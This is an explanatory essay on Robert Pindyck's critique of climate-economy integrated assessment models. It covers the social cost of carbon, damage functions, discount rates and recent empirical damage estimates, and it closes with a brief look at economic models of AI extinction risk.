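# Pindyck's critique of climate-economy models and what it implies for economic models of AI extinction risk

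## What climate-economy models compute and what Pindyck said against them

An integrated assessment model (IAM) is a set of equations that links the world economy, the greenhouse gases it emits, the warming those gases cause and the resulting economic damage. Economists use IAMs to work out how fast emissions should fall. Governments use them to estimate the social cost of carbon (SCC), the monetary value of the harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide (CO2). In 2013 Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that IAMs are almost useless for both tasks because their answers depend on inputs that nobody can measure. Defenders replied that governments have to decide anyway, and that a rough number is better than none.

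### Why a carbon price needs an estimate of harm

People who burn coal or gasoline pay for the fuel but not for the harm that the resulting warming does to others. A tax equal to that harm would make them take it into account, but setting the tax requires an estimate of the harm. Regulators need an estimate even where no tax exists, because a 1993 executive order requires US agencies to compare the costs and benefits of their rules. If a rule makes cars burn less fuel, its climate benefit counts as zero in that comparison unless the agency gives it a dollar value. In 2006 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration set a fuel-economy standard for light trucks without putting a dollar value on the CO2 emissions it would prevent. A federal appeals court ruled in 2008 that the agency's reasons for the omission were arbitrary and capricious, as *Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*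 recounts in Issues in Science and Technology.

The agencies' early figures varied widely. The Department of Transportation used $2 a ton for harm inside the United States and $33 for harm worldwide. The Department of Energy used $0 to $20, and the Environmental Protection Agency had preliminary worldwide figures of $40 and $68. In 2009 the government formed the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon to settle on common values, which the group published in its *Technical Support Document* (2010).

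### The parts of a model

Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, says that most economic analyses of climate policy have six elements. The first is a projection of emissions, with and without a policy to restrain them, based on forecasts of GDP and of the CO2 released per dollar of GDP. The second is a projection of how much CO2 will stay in the atmosphere. The third is an estimate of the warming that this concentration will cause. The key number here is climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in temperature from a doubling of atmospheric CO2. Nordhaus (2011), in *Integrated Economic and Climate Modeling*, gave a best estimate of about 3 °C and a range of 2 to 4.5 °C.

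The fourth element is the economic impact. A damage function converts the temperature rise into a percentage loss of GDP, which is meant to cover illness and social disruption as well as lost output. Pindyck considers this the most speculative part of the analysis. The fifth is the cost of cutting emissions, now and in the future, which requires a guess about technologies that do not exist yet. The sixth is a set of assumptions about welfare, because the modeler has to weigh the consumption people give up today to cut emissions against the losses other people avoid much later.

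William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, combined these elements in the best-known IAM, the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model (DICE), which dates from around 1990. DICE is distinctive because it treats a stable climate as a kind of capital. A society can spend part of its output on lowering emissions, much as it spends on machines or schools, giving up some consumption now for more later. The computer then searches for the path of emission cuts that yields the highest total welfare over time. In the model, warming reduces output, and lower output in turn changes emissions. Nordhaus sees this feedback as the reason to build an integrated model, since climate scientists usually take emissions as given and leave out the economy's response.

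### From a model run to a price per ton

An analyst who wants an SCC runs the model twice. The first run gives a path of world consumption. The analyst then adds one ton of CO2 in a chosen year, runs the model again, and gets a path that is very slightly different. The SCC is the present value of the difference:

SCC = Σ (Cₜ − C′ₜ) / (1 + R)ᵗ

Cₜ is consumption t years after the emission in the first run, C′ₜ is consumption in the same year with the extra ton, and R is the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the analyst marks down future consumption. The sum covers centuries because much of the CO2 stays in the air that long. A dollar of consumption lost 50 years from now adds 23 cents to the SCC at a discount rate of 3 percent, and 9 cents at 5 percent.

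To estimate the climate benefit of a rule, an agency multiplies the SCC by the tons of emissions the rule would prevent each year, discounts the results and adds them up. This works for small changes, where one ton does about as much harm as the next. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon declined to say whether the SCC was suitable for policies big enough to shift the world's total emissions.

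The group ran three models and gave them equal weight. The first was DICE, which treats the world as a single economy. In DICE, damage in one year leaves less to invest and so lowers output in later years, which raises the SCC by about a quarter compared with a calculation that holds GDP fixed. Chris Hope developed the second, PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect), in 1991 for European decision-makers. PAGE covers eight regions and takes economic growth as given. It treats catastrophe as a random event whose probability rises once warming passes a threshold. The third was FUND (Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation, and Distribution), which Richard Tol began in the early 1990s. FUND adds up separate damages for eight sectors, such as forestry and sea-level rise, in sixteen regions. Some regions gain from mild warming, and total damage can be negative.

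The group ran all three models with the same assumptions about climate sensitivity, the same growth and emissions scenarios, and the same three discount rates. It left everything else as the developers had it, including the damage functions. It acknowledged that these functions were incomplete and highly uncertain, but found no better way to convert warming into dollars short of starting its own research program. The central figure was $21 a ton. Three years later the group repeated the exercise with newer versions of the models. Pindyck gives the new central figure as $33, but the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2013), as revised that November, gives $32. The values below are for a ton emitted in 2010, in 2007 dollars.

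| Discount rate | 2010 report | 2013 update |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent, average | $4.70 | $11 |
| 3 percent, average | $21.40 | $32 |
| 2.5 percent, average | $35.10 | $51 |
| 3 percent, 95th percentile | $64.90 | $89 |

The central estimate rose by half, entirely because of changes inside the models. The group had kept the same discount rates, scenarios and climate sensitivity. Some of the changes brought a model into line with newer climate science. In DICE, for example, the shallow ocean now took up 12 percent of the atmosphere's carbon each decade, down from 18.9 percent, which left more carbon in the air. Other changes reflected a modeler's revised view of damage. Tol limited how much people could save on heating in a warmer world, which accounted for much of the change in FUND's average result. A reader could take the revisions as evidence that the models were improving, or that the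 official price depended heavily on the judgment of three developers.

### The verdict of 2013

Pindyck took the second view. His article calls IAMs "close to useless as tools for policy analysis", and two years later Pindyck (2015), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, described that phrase as generous and boiled the case down to four charges:

1. Modelers are free to choose inputs such as the discount rate, and the choice can move the SCC from a few dollars to several hundred.
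2. Nobody knows climate sensitivity well, because it depends on feedbacks in the climate system whose strength scientists cannot pin down.
3. Neither theory nor data stands behind the damage function.
4. IAMs provide no information about how likely a climate catastrophe is or how bad it would be, although that possibility is the main reason for a strict policy.

Pindyck also makes a complaint about honesty. He argues that a big computer model looks like science and so lends authority to what is really the modeler's opinion. This criticism fits some IAMs better than others. A US model called IGEM has about 4,000 variables per simulated year and 40,000 lines of code, and according to Nordhaus, its developers have never transferred it to another institution. DICE, by contrast, is small, and anyone can download it.

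The modelers also acknowledged how little they knew. Nordhaus wrote in 2011 that knowledge of climate damages was "very meager", and he warned that the damage function in DICE rested on estimates for warming of 1 to 4 °C. The Working Group called its own figures provisional. The two sides therefore agree about much of the ignorance but disagree about whether a number computed in spite of it helps or misleads the people who use it. Two builders of IAMs sided with Pindyck. Dowlatabadi and Morgan, writing with colleagues in Issues in Science and Technology, say they led work on one of the first such models in the 1990s and gave it up after a decade, partly because it could produce almost any outcome once they allowed for uncertainty about its structure. They still think a well-built IAM can give useful qualitative insights.

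Pindyck's position is close to that. He praised the early models, especially Nordhaus's, as "pedagogical devices" that helped economists see how emissions build up, warm the planet and reduce consumption. He objects to using such models to forecast or to find the best policy.

He also did not conclude that governments should wait. The 2013 article compares cutting emissions to buying insurance, because society pays now to make a catastrophe less likely. It reports an argument for imposing a carbon tax at the official $21 or $33 and adjusting it as knowledge improves, and cites another of Pindyck's articles in support. On this view, the official figure can serve as a politically acceptable starting point even if nobody believes the calculation behind it.

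### The Limits to Growth models

Pindyck used a controversy from the early 1970s to show how a computer model can mislead the public. Jay Forrester, a professor of management at MIT, published a simulation of the world in *World Dynamics* (1971). A team that included Donella and Dennis Meadows expanded it for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome, an international group concerned with humanity's long-term future. In their simulations, population and industry grew exponentially, hit limits on resources, food or pollution, and collapsed within about a hundred years.

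In 1973 Nordhaus attacked Forrester's model in a review titled "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data". The model had 43 variables, and Nordhaus wrote that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data or empirical studies" (quoted by Ugo Bardi in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems*, 2018). He explained his main objections in an interview with Oltmans (1974), in *On Growth*. Forrester had assumed that population grows faster as people get richer, when almost every study found the opposite. He had left out technological progress. He had also left out prices, so nobody in the simulated world economized on a resource as it ran short. Nordhaus preferred models of one or two equations, and said that with a model as large as Forrester's "you don't have a prayer of understanding what you've built". He also thought the computer gave the forecast a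 dignity it would otherwise have lacked.

How much the missing technology mattered became clear when Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, rebuilt the argument as a simple growth model. Land is fixed, natural resources run down at a rate μ, and population grows at a rate n. Without technological progress, output per person falls forever. With progress at a yearly rate a, and with enough scope to substitute other inputs for scarce ones, output per person rises as long as

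a > 0.2n + 0.1μ

where 0.2 is the share of land and resources together in production and 0.1 is the share of resources alone. For population growth of 1 percent and depletion of 0.5 percent a year, the threshold is 0.25 percent. Actual progress in rich countries had been 1 to 2 percent. One number that Forrester had in effect set to zero therefore decided between collapse and endless growth. Nordhaus was careful about what this proved. If a vital resource has no substitute and technology stands still, decline follows even with perfect markets, so the question is an empirical one. He doubted that even the best economic models could do more than frame it.

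Other critics tested the simulations directly. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom* (eoinaldo) recounts how researchers at the University of Sussex started Forrester's model in 1850 instead of 1900 and got a collapse in 1970. Allen (1975), at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, concluded in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* that Forrester and Meadows had overstated the case for their model as a policy tool.

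Forrester replied in 1974 that Nordhaus had taken a single equation from the model's population section, held everything else constant, and compared the result with historical data in which everything had changed at once. He argued that the whole model, when run, gave birth rates that broadly matched the record. That answers one of Nordhaus's tests but doesn't supply the missing technology. Economists also mostly overlooked the Meadows team's fairly accurate projection of atmospheric CO2. The team projected that it would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 if fossil fuel use kept growing, and the measured value was about 370.

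Pindyck says he does not equate IAMs with these models, since IAM developers try to build on climate science and economics wherever they can. The lesson he takes from the episode is that people readily trusted weak equations once a computer had solved them. Bardi, who defends *The Limits to Growth*, notes that Nordhaus accused Forrester of lacking humility for simulating the world to the end of the twenty-first century, and then did the same with DICE. The comparison is fair on the time horizon but weaker on data, because Nordhaus fitted DICE to published estimates. For climate damage, though, those estimates were few and covered only moderate warming.

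### Why the dispute bears on AI

Economists now also build models in which artificial intelligence speeds up economic growth but might end humanity, and ask how much of that risk the extra growth would justify. Charles Jones of Stanford University has built one. These models have only a handful of equations, so the complaint about black boxes hardly applies to them. But their answers depend on the probability of extinction, and there is no record of past cases from which to estimate it. Pindyck saw a similar problem with climate catastrophe. He compared it to the Cold War, when no data or model could give a reliable probability of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and analysts had to reason from what seemed plausible. Both of his papers are about climate alone. Whether his criticisms apply to the AI models depends on what those models assume and on whether economists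 present them as teaching devices or as guides to policy.

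## Damage functions without theory or data

Pindyck criticizes the damage function most harshly. Economists can at least draw on physics when they argue about climate sensitivity, Pindyck writes, but they know almost nothing about what a given amount of warming will cost, so the developers of IAMs make up an equation and the numbers in it.

The equation usually works as a multiplier on GDP:

GDPₜ = L(Tₜ) × GDP′ₜ

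GDP′ₜ is what GDP would be in year t without warming, and Tₜ is the rise in temperature by that year. L equals 1 when there is no warming and falls as the temperature rises, so a value of 0.97 means that warming costs 3 percent of output. The 2008 version of DICE used an inverse-quadratic form:

L(T) = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T²)

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard University, suggested an exponential-quadratic form in 2009:

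L(T) = exp(−βT²)

The modeler has to choose the coefficients π₁, π₂ and β.

Economic theory supports neither equation. It gives reasons to expect that heat will hurt harvests and that people will spend more on cooling, but not that total damage will grow with the square of the temperature. More detailed models contain more equations with the same problem. Tol introduced equations for single sectors in FUND with the words "The assumed model is", and conceded at one point that the model was ad hoc.

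Without a theory, modelers would need data to determine the shape of the damage function, and the existing data are too limited. Economists have measured how hot weather affects crops, deaths and output, and Pindyck expects them to learn more from this work. But the records cover only a few decades and small variations in temperature, so they include no observations of an economy 20 or 50 years after a rise of 5 °C.

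Modelers therefore fall back on common opinion. Pindyck says most choose coefficients that put the loss near zero at 1 °C, at 1 or 2 percent at 2 °C, and at 2 to 4 percent at 3 or 4 °C. In 2008 Nordhaus cited an estimate from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, that 4 °C of warming could cost 1 to 5 percent of GDP. The IPCC had taken that range from its own survey of several IAMs, which Pindyck calls "a bit circular". The range therefore can't count as independent support for a model, though the surveyed models may still have had evidence behind them.

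Although Pindyck calls the damage functions "made up", he objects specifically to putting 5 or 7 °C of warming into them and treating the result as information. He allows that bad damage functions might do little harm at 2 or 3 °C, where most economists expect small losses, but adds that those economists could all be wrong.

### Four curves that nearly agree at 3 °C

Suppose everyone accepts a loss of 2.5 percent of GDP at 3 °C, and π₁ is zero, so only π₂ remains. For the inverse-quadratic form, 1 + 9π₂ must equal 1/0.975, so π₂ is about 0.00285. At 6 °C the denominator is 1 + 36 × 0.00285, or 1.103, and the loss is 9.3 percent.

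Now suppose the modeler decides that damage will rise faster than that. Pindyck uses this case in the 2015 article, where the modeler replaces the square with a cube:

L(T) = 1 / (1 + π₁T + π₂T³)

The same loss at 3 °C now requires a π₂ of about 0.00095. At 6 °C the denominator is 1 + 216 × 0.00095, or 1.205, and the loss is 17 percent.

Weitzman later proposed a function with a much higher power:

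L(T) = 1 / (1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754)

It behaves much like the DICE function up to about 3 °C and then turns down sharply.

| Damage function | Loss at 2 °C | 3 °C | 4 °C | 6 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-quadratic | 1.1% | 2.5% | 4.4% | 9.3% |
| Exponential-quadratic | 1.1% | 2.5% | 4.4% | 9.6% |
| Inverse-cubic | 0.8% | 2.5% | 5.7% | 17% |
| Weitzman's higher-power function | 1.0% | 2.9% | 8.9% | 50% |

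At 2 °C the four curves lie within half a percentage point of each other. World output changes by more than that from year to year for reasons unrelated to the climate, so it would be hard to tell which curve is right even with a good record of 2 °C of warming. At 6 °C the largest loss is five times the smallest. The exponential-quadratic form, which Pindyck describes as allowing for greater losses at high temperatures, hardly differs from the DICE form even at 6 °C. The differences between the curves come mostly from the power on T, and drawing π₂ at random from a probability distribution would not help to choose that power.

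The example does not support the pessimistic curves either. Weitzman's function gives a loss of 50 percent at 6 °C because Weitzman chose its numbers to produce that result. A loss of 9 percent may well be absurdly low for a world 6 °C hotter, but none of these equations provides evidence for that judgment.

### Whether warming lowers output or slows its growth

All four functions assume that warming lowers each year's GDP without changing the underlying growth path, so the loss would disappear if the temperature fell back. Economists call this a level effect, and assuming it may matter more than the shape of the functions. With a growth effect, warming lowers the rate at which GDP grows, and the losses accumulate.

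If an economy grows by 2 percent a year, a level effect of 2.5 percent leaves it 2.5 percent poorer in every year than it would otherwise have been. A growth effect that cuts the rate from 2 to 1.75 percent leaves it 2.4 percent poorer after ten years, 12 percent poorer after fifty and 22 percent poorer after a hundred. An economist with only ten years of data could not tell from the size of the loss which effect had caused it.

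Pindyck thinks a growth effect is more plausible. Some damage is permanent, such as deaths in extreme weather or the destruction of an ecosystem. Money spent on coping with warming is also not available for research or new machines. Pindyck sketches this second mechanism by splitting the capital stock K into a productive part and a protective part, Kₐ(T), which includes sea walls, pumps and air conditioning and has to grow as the temperature rises. The yearly growth of productive capital is then

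I − dK − Kₐ′(T) × Ṫ

where I is investment, d is the rate at which capital wears out, Kₐ′(T) is the extra protective capital needed per degree, and Ṫ is the yearly rise in temperature. The last term vanishes when the temperature stops rising. Extra protection therefore slows growth while the world warms, but this mechanism alone doesn't justify a drag that goes on forever.

Pindyck also cites a 2012 study by Dell, Jones and Olken, which covered 136 countries over 50 years and found that higher temperatures reduced the growth of GDP and not just its level. Bansal and Ochoa found that higher temperatures reduced growth in 147 countries between 1950 and 2007.

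*Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), a review of recent studies, distinguishes temporary, persistent and permanent effects on growth. After a single hot year, GDP may return to its old path or stay on a lower one. If the effect is persistent, growth is weak for some time and then returns to its original rate. To find out which effect occurred, researchers have to follow each economy for years after the hot year, while wars, oil prices and elections also affect it.

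Estimates of the damage depend heavily on whether warming reduces the level of GDP or its growth rate. In a 2015 study, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel let temperature affect growth and projected that unchecked warming would cut world GDP per person by 23 percent by 2100. The current version of DICE, in which warming affects the level of GDP, puts the loss in 2100 under present policies at 4.4 percent. The two figures assume different amounts of warming, but that accounts for only part of the gap.

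### The forecast that data would settle it

Gilbert Metcalf of Tufts University and James Stock of Harvard University accepted that existing damage functions were weak but drew the opposite lesson. Metcalf and Stock (2017), in *Integrated Assessment Models and the Social Cost of Carbon*, explain that early modelers compared hot countries with cold ones, which differ in many ways besides climate. Newer studies used changes in weather within a country. The economy doesn't determine whether a summer is hot, so these studies isolate the effect of heat more convincingly, although people can adapt to slow change in ways they can't adapt to one bad year. Other researchers estimated different types of damage separately and added them up. One team combined insurance records of buildings on the US East Coast with elevation maps and hurricane tracks to estimate losses from higher seas and stronger storms.

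Metcalf and Stock were optimistic that such work would produce "substantially better-identified estimates of damage functions". They expected research to narrow the range of uncertainty, in some cases substantially, and with it the range of the SCC, though they did not expect economists ever to agree on the true function. They thought it made no sense to abandon IAMs just as the evidence was about to improve them.

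They also conceded that the new data would cover only the small amount of warming so far, and that a climate catastrophe would cause damage through largely different channels. Their reply therefore applies to moderate warming and does not answer Pindyck's complaint about 5 °C.

### What changed in DICE

The 2023 revision of DICE shows what a modeler could do with six more years of research. Barrage and Nordhaus (2023), in *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, still use a quadratic, now written directly as the share of output lost:

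Ω(T) = 0.003467 × T²

The coefficient comes from adding three figures for the loss at 3 °C. A synthesis of published studies contributes 1.62 percent of output, up from 1.22 percent in the 2016 version. A study of tipping points, thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system change abruptly, adds 1 percent. The modelers add the last 0.5 percent as their own adjustment for everything left out. The total of 3.12 percent is almost twice the 2016 figure.

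So nearly half of the estimated damage at 3 °C rests on one tipping-point study and a judgment call. The studies in the synthesis also mostly omit extreme events, social unrest and the loss of species. This is still an improvement on 2008, because a reader can see where each part of the estimate comes from and replace any part that looks wrong.

Barrage and Nordhaus largely concede Pindyck's point for warming above 4 °C. Their equation gives a loss of 12.5 percent at 6 °C, but they put "a warning label" on such uses because the estimates behind it still stop at 4 °C. They defend the limited range by arguing that their scenarios stay within it for the first hundred years. In the published version, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) project 3.6 °C by 2100 under current policies. If that projection is right, a bad extrapolation has little effect on the central estimate for this century, but a much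 larger one on estimates of what an unlikely 6 °C would cost, the case that matters most to Pindyck.

The revision didn't settle the damage at 3 °C either. Barrage and Nordhaus also ran DICE with a damage function based on Howard and Sterner's literature survey, and this function gives a loss of 9 percent at 3 °C. The change raised the SCC for 2020 from $50 to $124 a ton. It also allowed a 2 °C limit to pass a cost-benefit test that it fails with the standard function.

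Wijst, Bosello, Dasgupta and their colleagues used a different method and found a similar loss in *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature*. They built damage functions from models of physical impacts and estimated a loss of 10 to 12 percent of GDP in 2100 with 3 °C of warming. Their estimates leave out health, tipping points and biodiversity. On the central estimates, the best policy keeps warming below 2 °C.

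### Estimates from the temperature record

Most studies of weather and GDP use a table with one row per country per year. The economist removes the effects of whatever stays constant within a country, such as its geography, and whatever affected all countries in the same year, such as the 2008 financial crisis. That leaves differences such as an unusually hot year in India, and the economist checks whether growth there was also unusually low that year. Bilal and Känzig report that earlier estimates, including several from studies like these, imply a loss of 1 to 3 percent of GDP per degree of warming.

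Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig saw a flaw in this method: removing everything that countries have in common in a given year also removes any worldwide rise in temperature. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2024), they instead compared natural swings in average global temperature with later changes in GDP. They found far larger losses, which they attribute to extreme weather, because it is closely related to global temperature but not to the temperature of a single country.

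Bilal and Känzig's estimates have changed between versions. In August 2024, Harvard Gazette (2024) reported an SCC of $1,056 a ton and quoted Bilal's estimate that another 2 °C of warming by the end of the century would halve output compared with a world without climate change. A November 2024 draft put the loss at 12 percent of world GDP per degree and the SCC at $1,367. The latest version, published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2026, gives a loss of more than 20 percent per degree and an SCC above $1,200. The loss per degree nearly doubled while the SCC changed little, so part of the increase may reflect a change in what the headline figure measures.

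The method's main weakness is that there is only one global temperature series. If a hot year coincides with an oil shock or a banking crisis, the data contain no cooler country for comparison. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* leaves out Bilal and Känzig's result for this reason. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a research center at a French business school, considers the method useful for checking whether country-level studies miss shocks that countries share or that spread through supply chains, but says it cannot show which places suffer most.

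Trade also complicates both methods. If a drought in one country raises prices in another, the second country's GDP partly reflects the first country's weather. Astier et al. (2026) show that if economists allow for such spillovers without restricting their form, they have more unknowns to estimate than data points. Every method in use, including Bilal and Känzig's, therefore restricts how the effects can spread. According to Astier et al., these restrictions have no basis in theory, are unlikely to hold between countries that trade, and are hard to test. Pindyck had complained that modelers assume the shape of the damage function. The newer work relies more on data, but it still has to assume how effects spread between countries.

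Estimates of climate damage can depend heavily on the data for a single country. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research estimated in Nature that climate change would cost $38 trillion a year by 2049. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, based an update of its climate scenarios on the paper (EDHEC Climate Institute, *Climate economics isn’t broken*). Critics then found anomalies in the data for Uzbekistan. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that the original paper implied a 62 percent loss of world GDP by 2100, about three times as much as similar earlier studies, and that removing Uzbekistan brought the estimate close to those of the earlier studies.

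Christof Schötz, a researcher at the Technical University of Munich and at the Potsdam Institute itself, raised a separate objection. Neighboring regions tend to boom and slump together, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Schötz argued that the results were no longer statistically significant after a proper correction for this. The authors corrected the data, changed their method, and reduced the estimated income loss after 26 years from 19 to 17 percent, with a wider margin of error. Nature judged these changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper in December 2025. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says they will submit a new version. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores links between distant regions in the same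 economic zone.

Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, argue that problems like these arise even in careful work. The effect of heat on an economy differs between places, and it changes within a place as people get richer and buy air conditioners. Letting the effect vary in both ways requires more data than researchers have, but holding it fixed biases the estimate. Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, gives some of the details in *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics* (2026). El Salvador and Iraq have about the same average temperature and similar incomes, but separate estimates of the effect for the two countries have opposite signs. Pielke also reports that in prominent papers, six or nine observations out of roughly 6,500 account for a quarter to a third of the estimated damage. These tend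 to be years of war, economic collapse or an oil boom that happened to have unusual weather.

Pielke concludes that no stable relationship exists between average temperature and total GDP. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. If a few odd years can shift an estimate by a third, the estimate is imprecise, but the relationship may still be real. Curtin and Burgess themselves recommend caution in using such estimates, and say their analysis does not deny that carbon emissions do harm or that some cuts are worth their cost.

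### How the structure of a model moves the price

These disputes affect estimates of the social cost of carbon (SCC). Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. For a ton emitted around 2020, the median was $39 and the mean was $132, pulled up by a minority of very high estimates. The odds that an estimate assumed damage persists or slows growth were about eight times as high in the top tenth as in the rest.

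Moore and colleagues then compared results with and without particular features. Many of these results came from studies that had run the same model both ways. Persistent damage, tipping points, and the assumption that extra goods cannot fully replace lost nature each raised the SCC by roughly half. Giving more weight to losses among poor people more than doubled it. Allowing governments to learn and adjust over time tended to lower it.

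They also broke down the variation in the estimates by cause. The discount rate accounted for 25 percent of the variation their analysis could explain. The choice of model, together with allowances for uncertainty about which model is right, accounted for 24 percent, persistent damage for 13 percent, and the coefficients of the damage function for only 6 percent. These shares depend on what researchers chose to vary, so they don't measure how uncertain each element is. But they suggest that a modeler who refines π₂ while taking the rest of the model as given is working on one of the smaller problems.

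Moore and colleagues reweighted the published estimates toward the features and discount rates that experts prefer. This raised the mean to $283 a ton, with a 5 to 95 percent range of $32 to $874. The reweighted estimate summarizes the literature better than a plain average, but the top of its range is still 27 times the bottom.

### Whether the range has narrowed

The range of damage estimates has widened in the nine years since Metcalf and Stock wrote, contrary to their forecast. In the standard version of DICE-2023, 3 °C of warming reduces output by about 3 percent. Other credible methods give losses three or four times as large, and Bilal and Känzig find that 1 °C reduces output by more than 20 percent. The social cost of carbon under current policies is $66 in DICE-2023 and above $1,200 in their paper.

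They were closer to the truth about the quality of the evidence. Economists now know much more about how heat affects harvests, deaths and output than they did in 2013, and Pindyck's 2015 claim that there is "no theory and no data" is too strong for the first few degrees of warming. Hsiang (2025), in *The Global Economic Impact of Climate Change*, argues that findings on output, health, conflict and migration are starting to form a coherent picture, in which the effects of unchecked warming are substantial, unequal and negative overall. Hsiang was also one of the critics who found the problem with Uzbekistan, so he does not accept weak studies uncritically. But agreeing that the effects are negative and substantial is not enough to set a price per ton.

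A wider range of estimates can also be a sign of learning. The older damage functions were similar partly because their authors relied on the same few studies and on each other's summaries. Independent methods have since produced more varied results. Most of these are higher than the old ones, so the old consensus, if wrong, was probably too low. Moore and colleagues found a mean SCC of $25 in papers from before 2008 and $168 in papers from 2016 onward.

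Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, compared policies across conflicting models without trying to decide which was right. They built 100 models from published parts, including five damage functions, found the best policy for each, and tested every policy in all 100 models. They measured regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a model than that model's best policy. Emitting 500 billion tons too much carbon caused about four times as much regret on average as emitting 500 billion tons too little, and about fifteen times as much in the worst cases. The policy with the smallest maximum regret brings CO2 emissions to zero by 2050, nearly thirty years earlier than the policy that does best when all the models count equally.

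The highest-regret cases are mostly those in which warming has a lasting effect on growth. A rule based only on the worst case gives great influence to whoever adds the most pessimistic damage function. Rennels and colleagues checked this by minimizing average regret instead, and the resulting policy was almost the same until 2050. They did not have to say how likely each damage function was, but they still had to choose which five to include.

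## Discount rates that decide the answer

Economists who agreed on a damage function could still disagree widely about the social cost of carbon if they chose different discount rates. Pindyck argues that once someone has picked the rate, the model hardly matters.

### The Ramsey rule

Most IAMs derive the discount rate from a measure of social welfare. They convert each year's consumption per person, C, into utility, U(C), and add up the utilities with less weight on later years:

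W = Σ U(Cₜ) × e^(−ρt), where U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1 − η)

The rate of time preference, ρ, is the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. If ρ is zero, people's welfare counts equally whenever they live. If ρ is 1.5 percent, welfare a century from now counts for less than a quarter as much as welfare today.

The curvature of utility, η, measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. An extra dollar adds C^(−η) to the utility of a person whose consumption is C. If people in 2100 consume twice as much as people today, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them when η is 1, and a quarter as much when η is 2. Jones's model of AI and extinction also uses η.

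Suppose consumption per person grows at a steady rate g. An extra dollar in year t, compared with an extra dollar today, is then worth

e^(−ρt) × (Cₜ/C₀)^(−η) = e^(−ρt) × e^(−ηgt) = e^(−(ρ + ηg)t)

Its value shrinks at a rate of ρ + ηg a year, which is therefore the discount rate:

R = ρ + ηg

Economists call this the Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who published the analysis behind it in 1928. It contains two separate reasons to discount. People may care less about the future simply because it comes later, and they may expect later generations to be richer and so to benefit less from an extra dollar. Someone who rejects the first reason can still accept the second. If people expect their descendants to be poorer, g is negative, and R can be negative too.

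### Stern and Nordhaus

In his 2007 review of the economics of climate change for the UK government, the British economist Nicholas Stern set ρ near zero because he thought it wrong to give people's welfare less weight for being born later. He set η at 1. Nordhaus tried to match market data and used a ρ of 1.5 percent and an η of 2. If consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the Ramsey rule gives a discount rate of about 2 percent for Stern and 5.5 percent for Nordhaus.

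*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) gives Stern's central rate as 1.4 percent and Nordhaus's long-term rate as 4.5 percent. Slower growth lowers both.

| Choice of parameters | R | Value today of $100 of damage in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stern, central rate | 1.4% | $24.90 |
| Stern, with 2 percent growth | 2.0% | $13.80 |
| Nordhaus, long-term rate | 4.5% | $1.23 |
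| Nordhaus, with 2 percent growth | 5.5% | $0.47 |

On these figures, Stern would pay 20 to 30 times as much today as Nordhaus would to prevent the same damage a century from now. In 2011, Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon (SCC) at about $11 a ton, while the emission cuts Stern recommended imply an SCC of more than $200.

The argument that followed was mostly about ρ, although η accounts for more of the gap between the two rates. With 2 percent growth, η contributes 2 percentage points and ρ contributes 1.5. A higher η represents a stronger dislike of inequality, here between poorer people now and richer people later. Pindyck considers anything from about 1 to 3 reasonable on that interpretation, while research on finance and the wider economy suggests 1.5 to at least 4. Someone who agreed with Stern that ρ should be zero but chose an η of 3 would get a rate of 6 percent, higher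 than Nordhaus's.

### Pindyck's inference

US government estimates show how much the discount rate matters when the models stay the same. The Interagency Working Group's 2016 update, which Metcalf and Stock reproduce, put the SCC for a ton emitted in 2020 at $12 with a 5 percent rate, $42 with 3 percent and $62 with 2.5 percent, in 2007 dollars.

Pindyck argues that the discount rate matters so much because climate change is slow. Cutting emissions costs money now, but most of the benefit arrives decades later. At a market rate of around 5 percent, that benefit is worth almost nothing today, while at around 1 percent it is large. Pindyck infers that anyone who believes in market rates should accept a social cost of carbon (SCC) of roughly $11, and anyone who prefers a very low rate on ethical grounds should accept roughly $200. He calls the model "almost a distraction" because choosing between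 DICE, PAGE and other integrated assessment models (IAMs) makes little difference by comparison.

Pindyck also denies that economics can supply the right rate. The behavior of investors and consumers suggests a ρ of 2 to 5 percent, and anything above 2 percent would make even a moderate climate policy hard to justify. But people who save for retirement are choosing for themselves, and it isn't obvious that a government should discount the welfare of people born a century later at the same rate.

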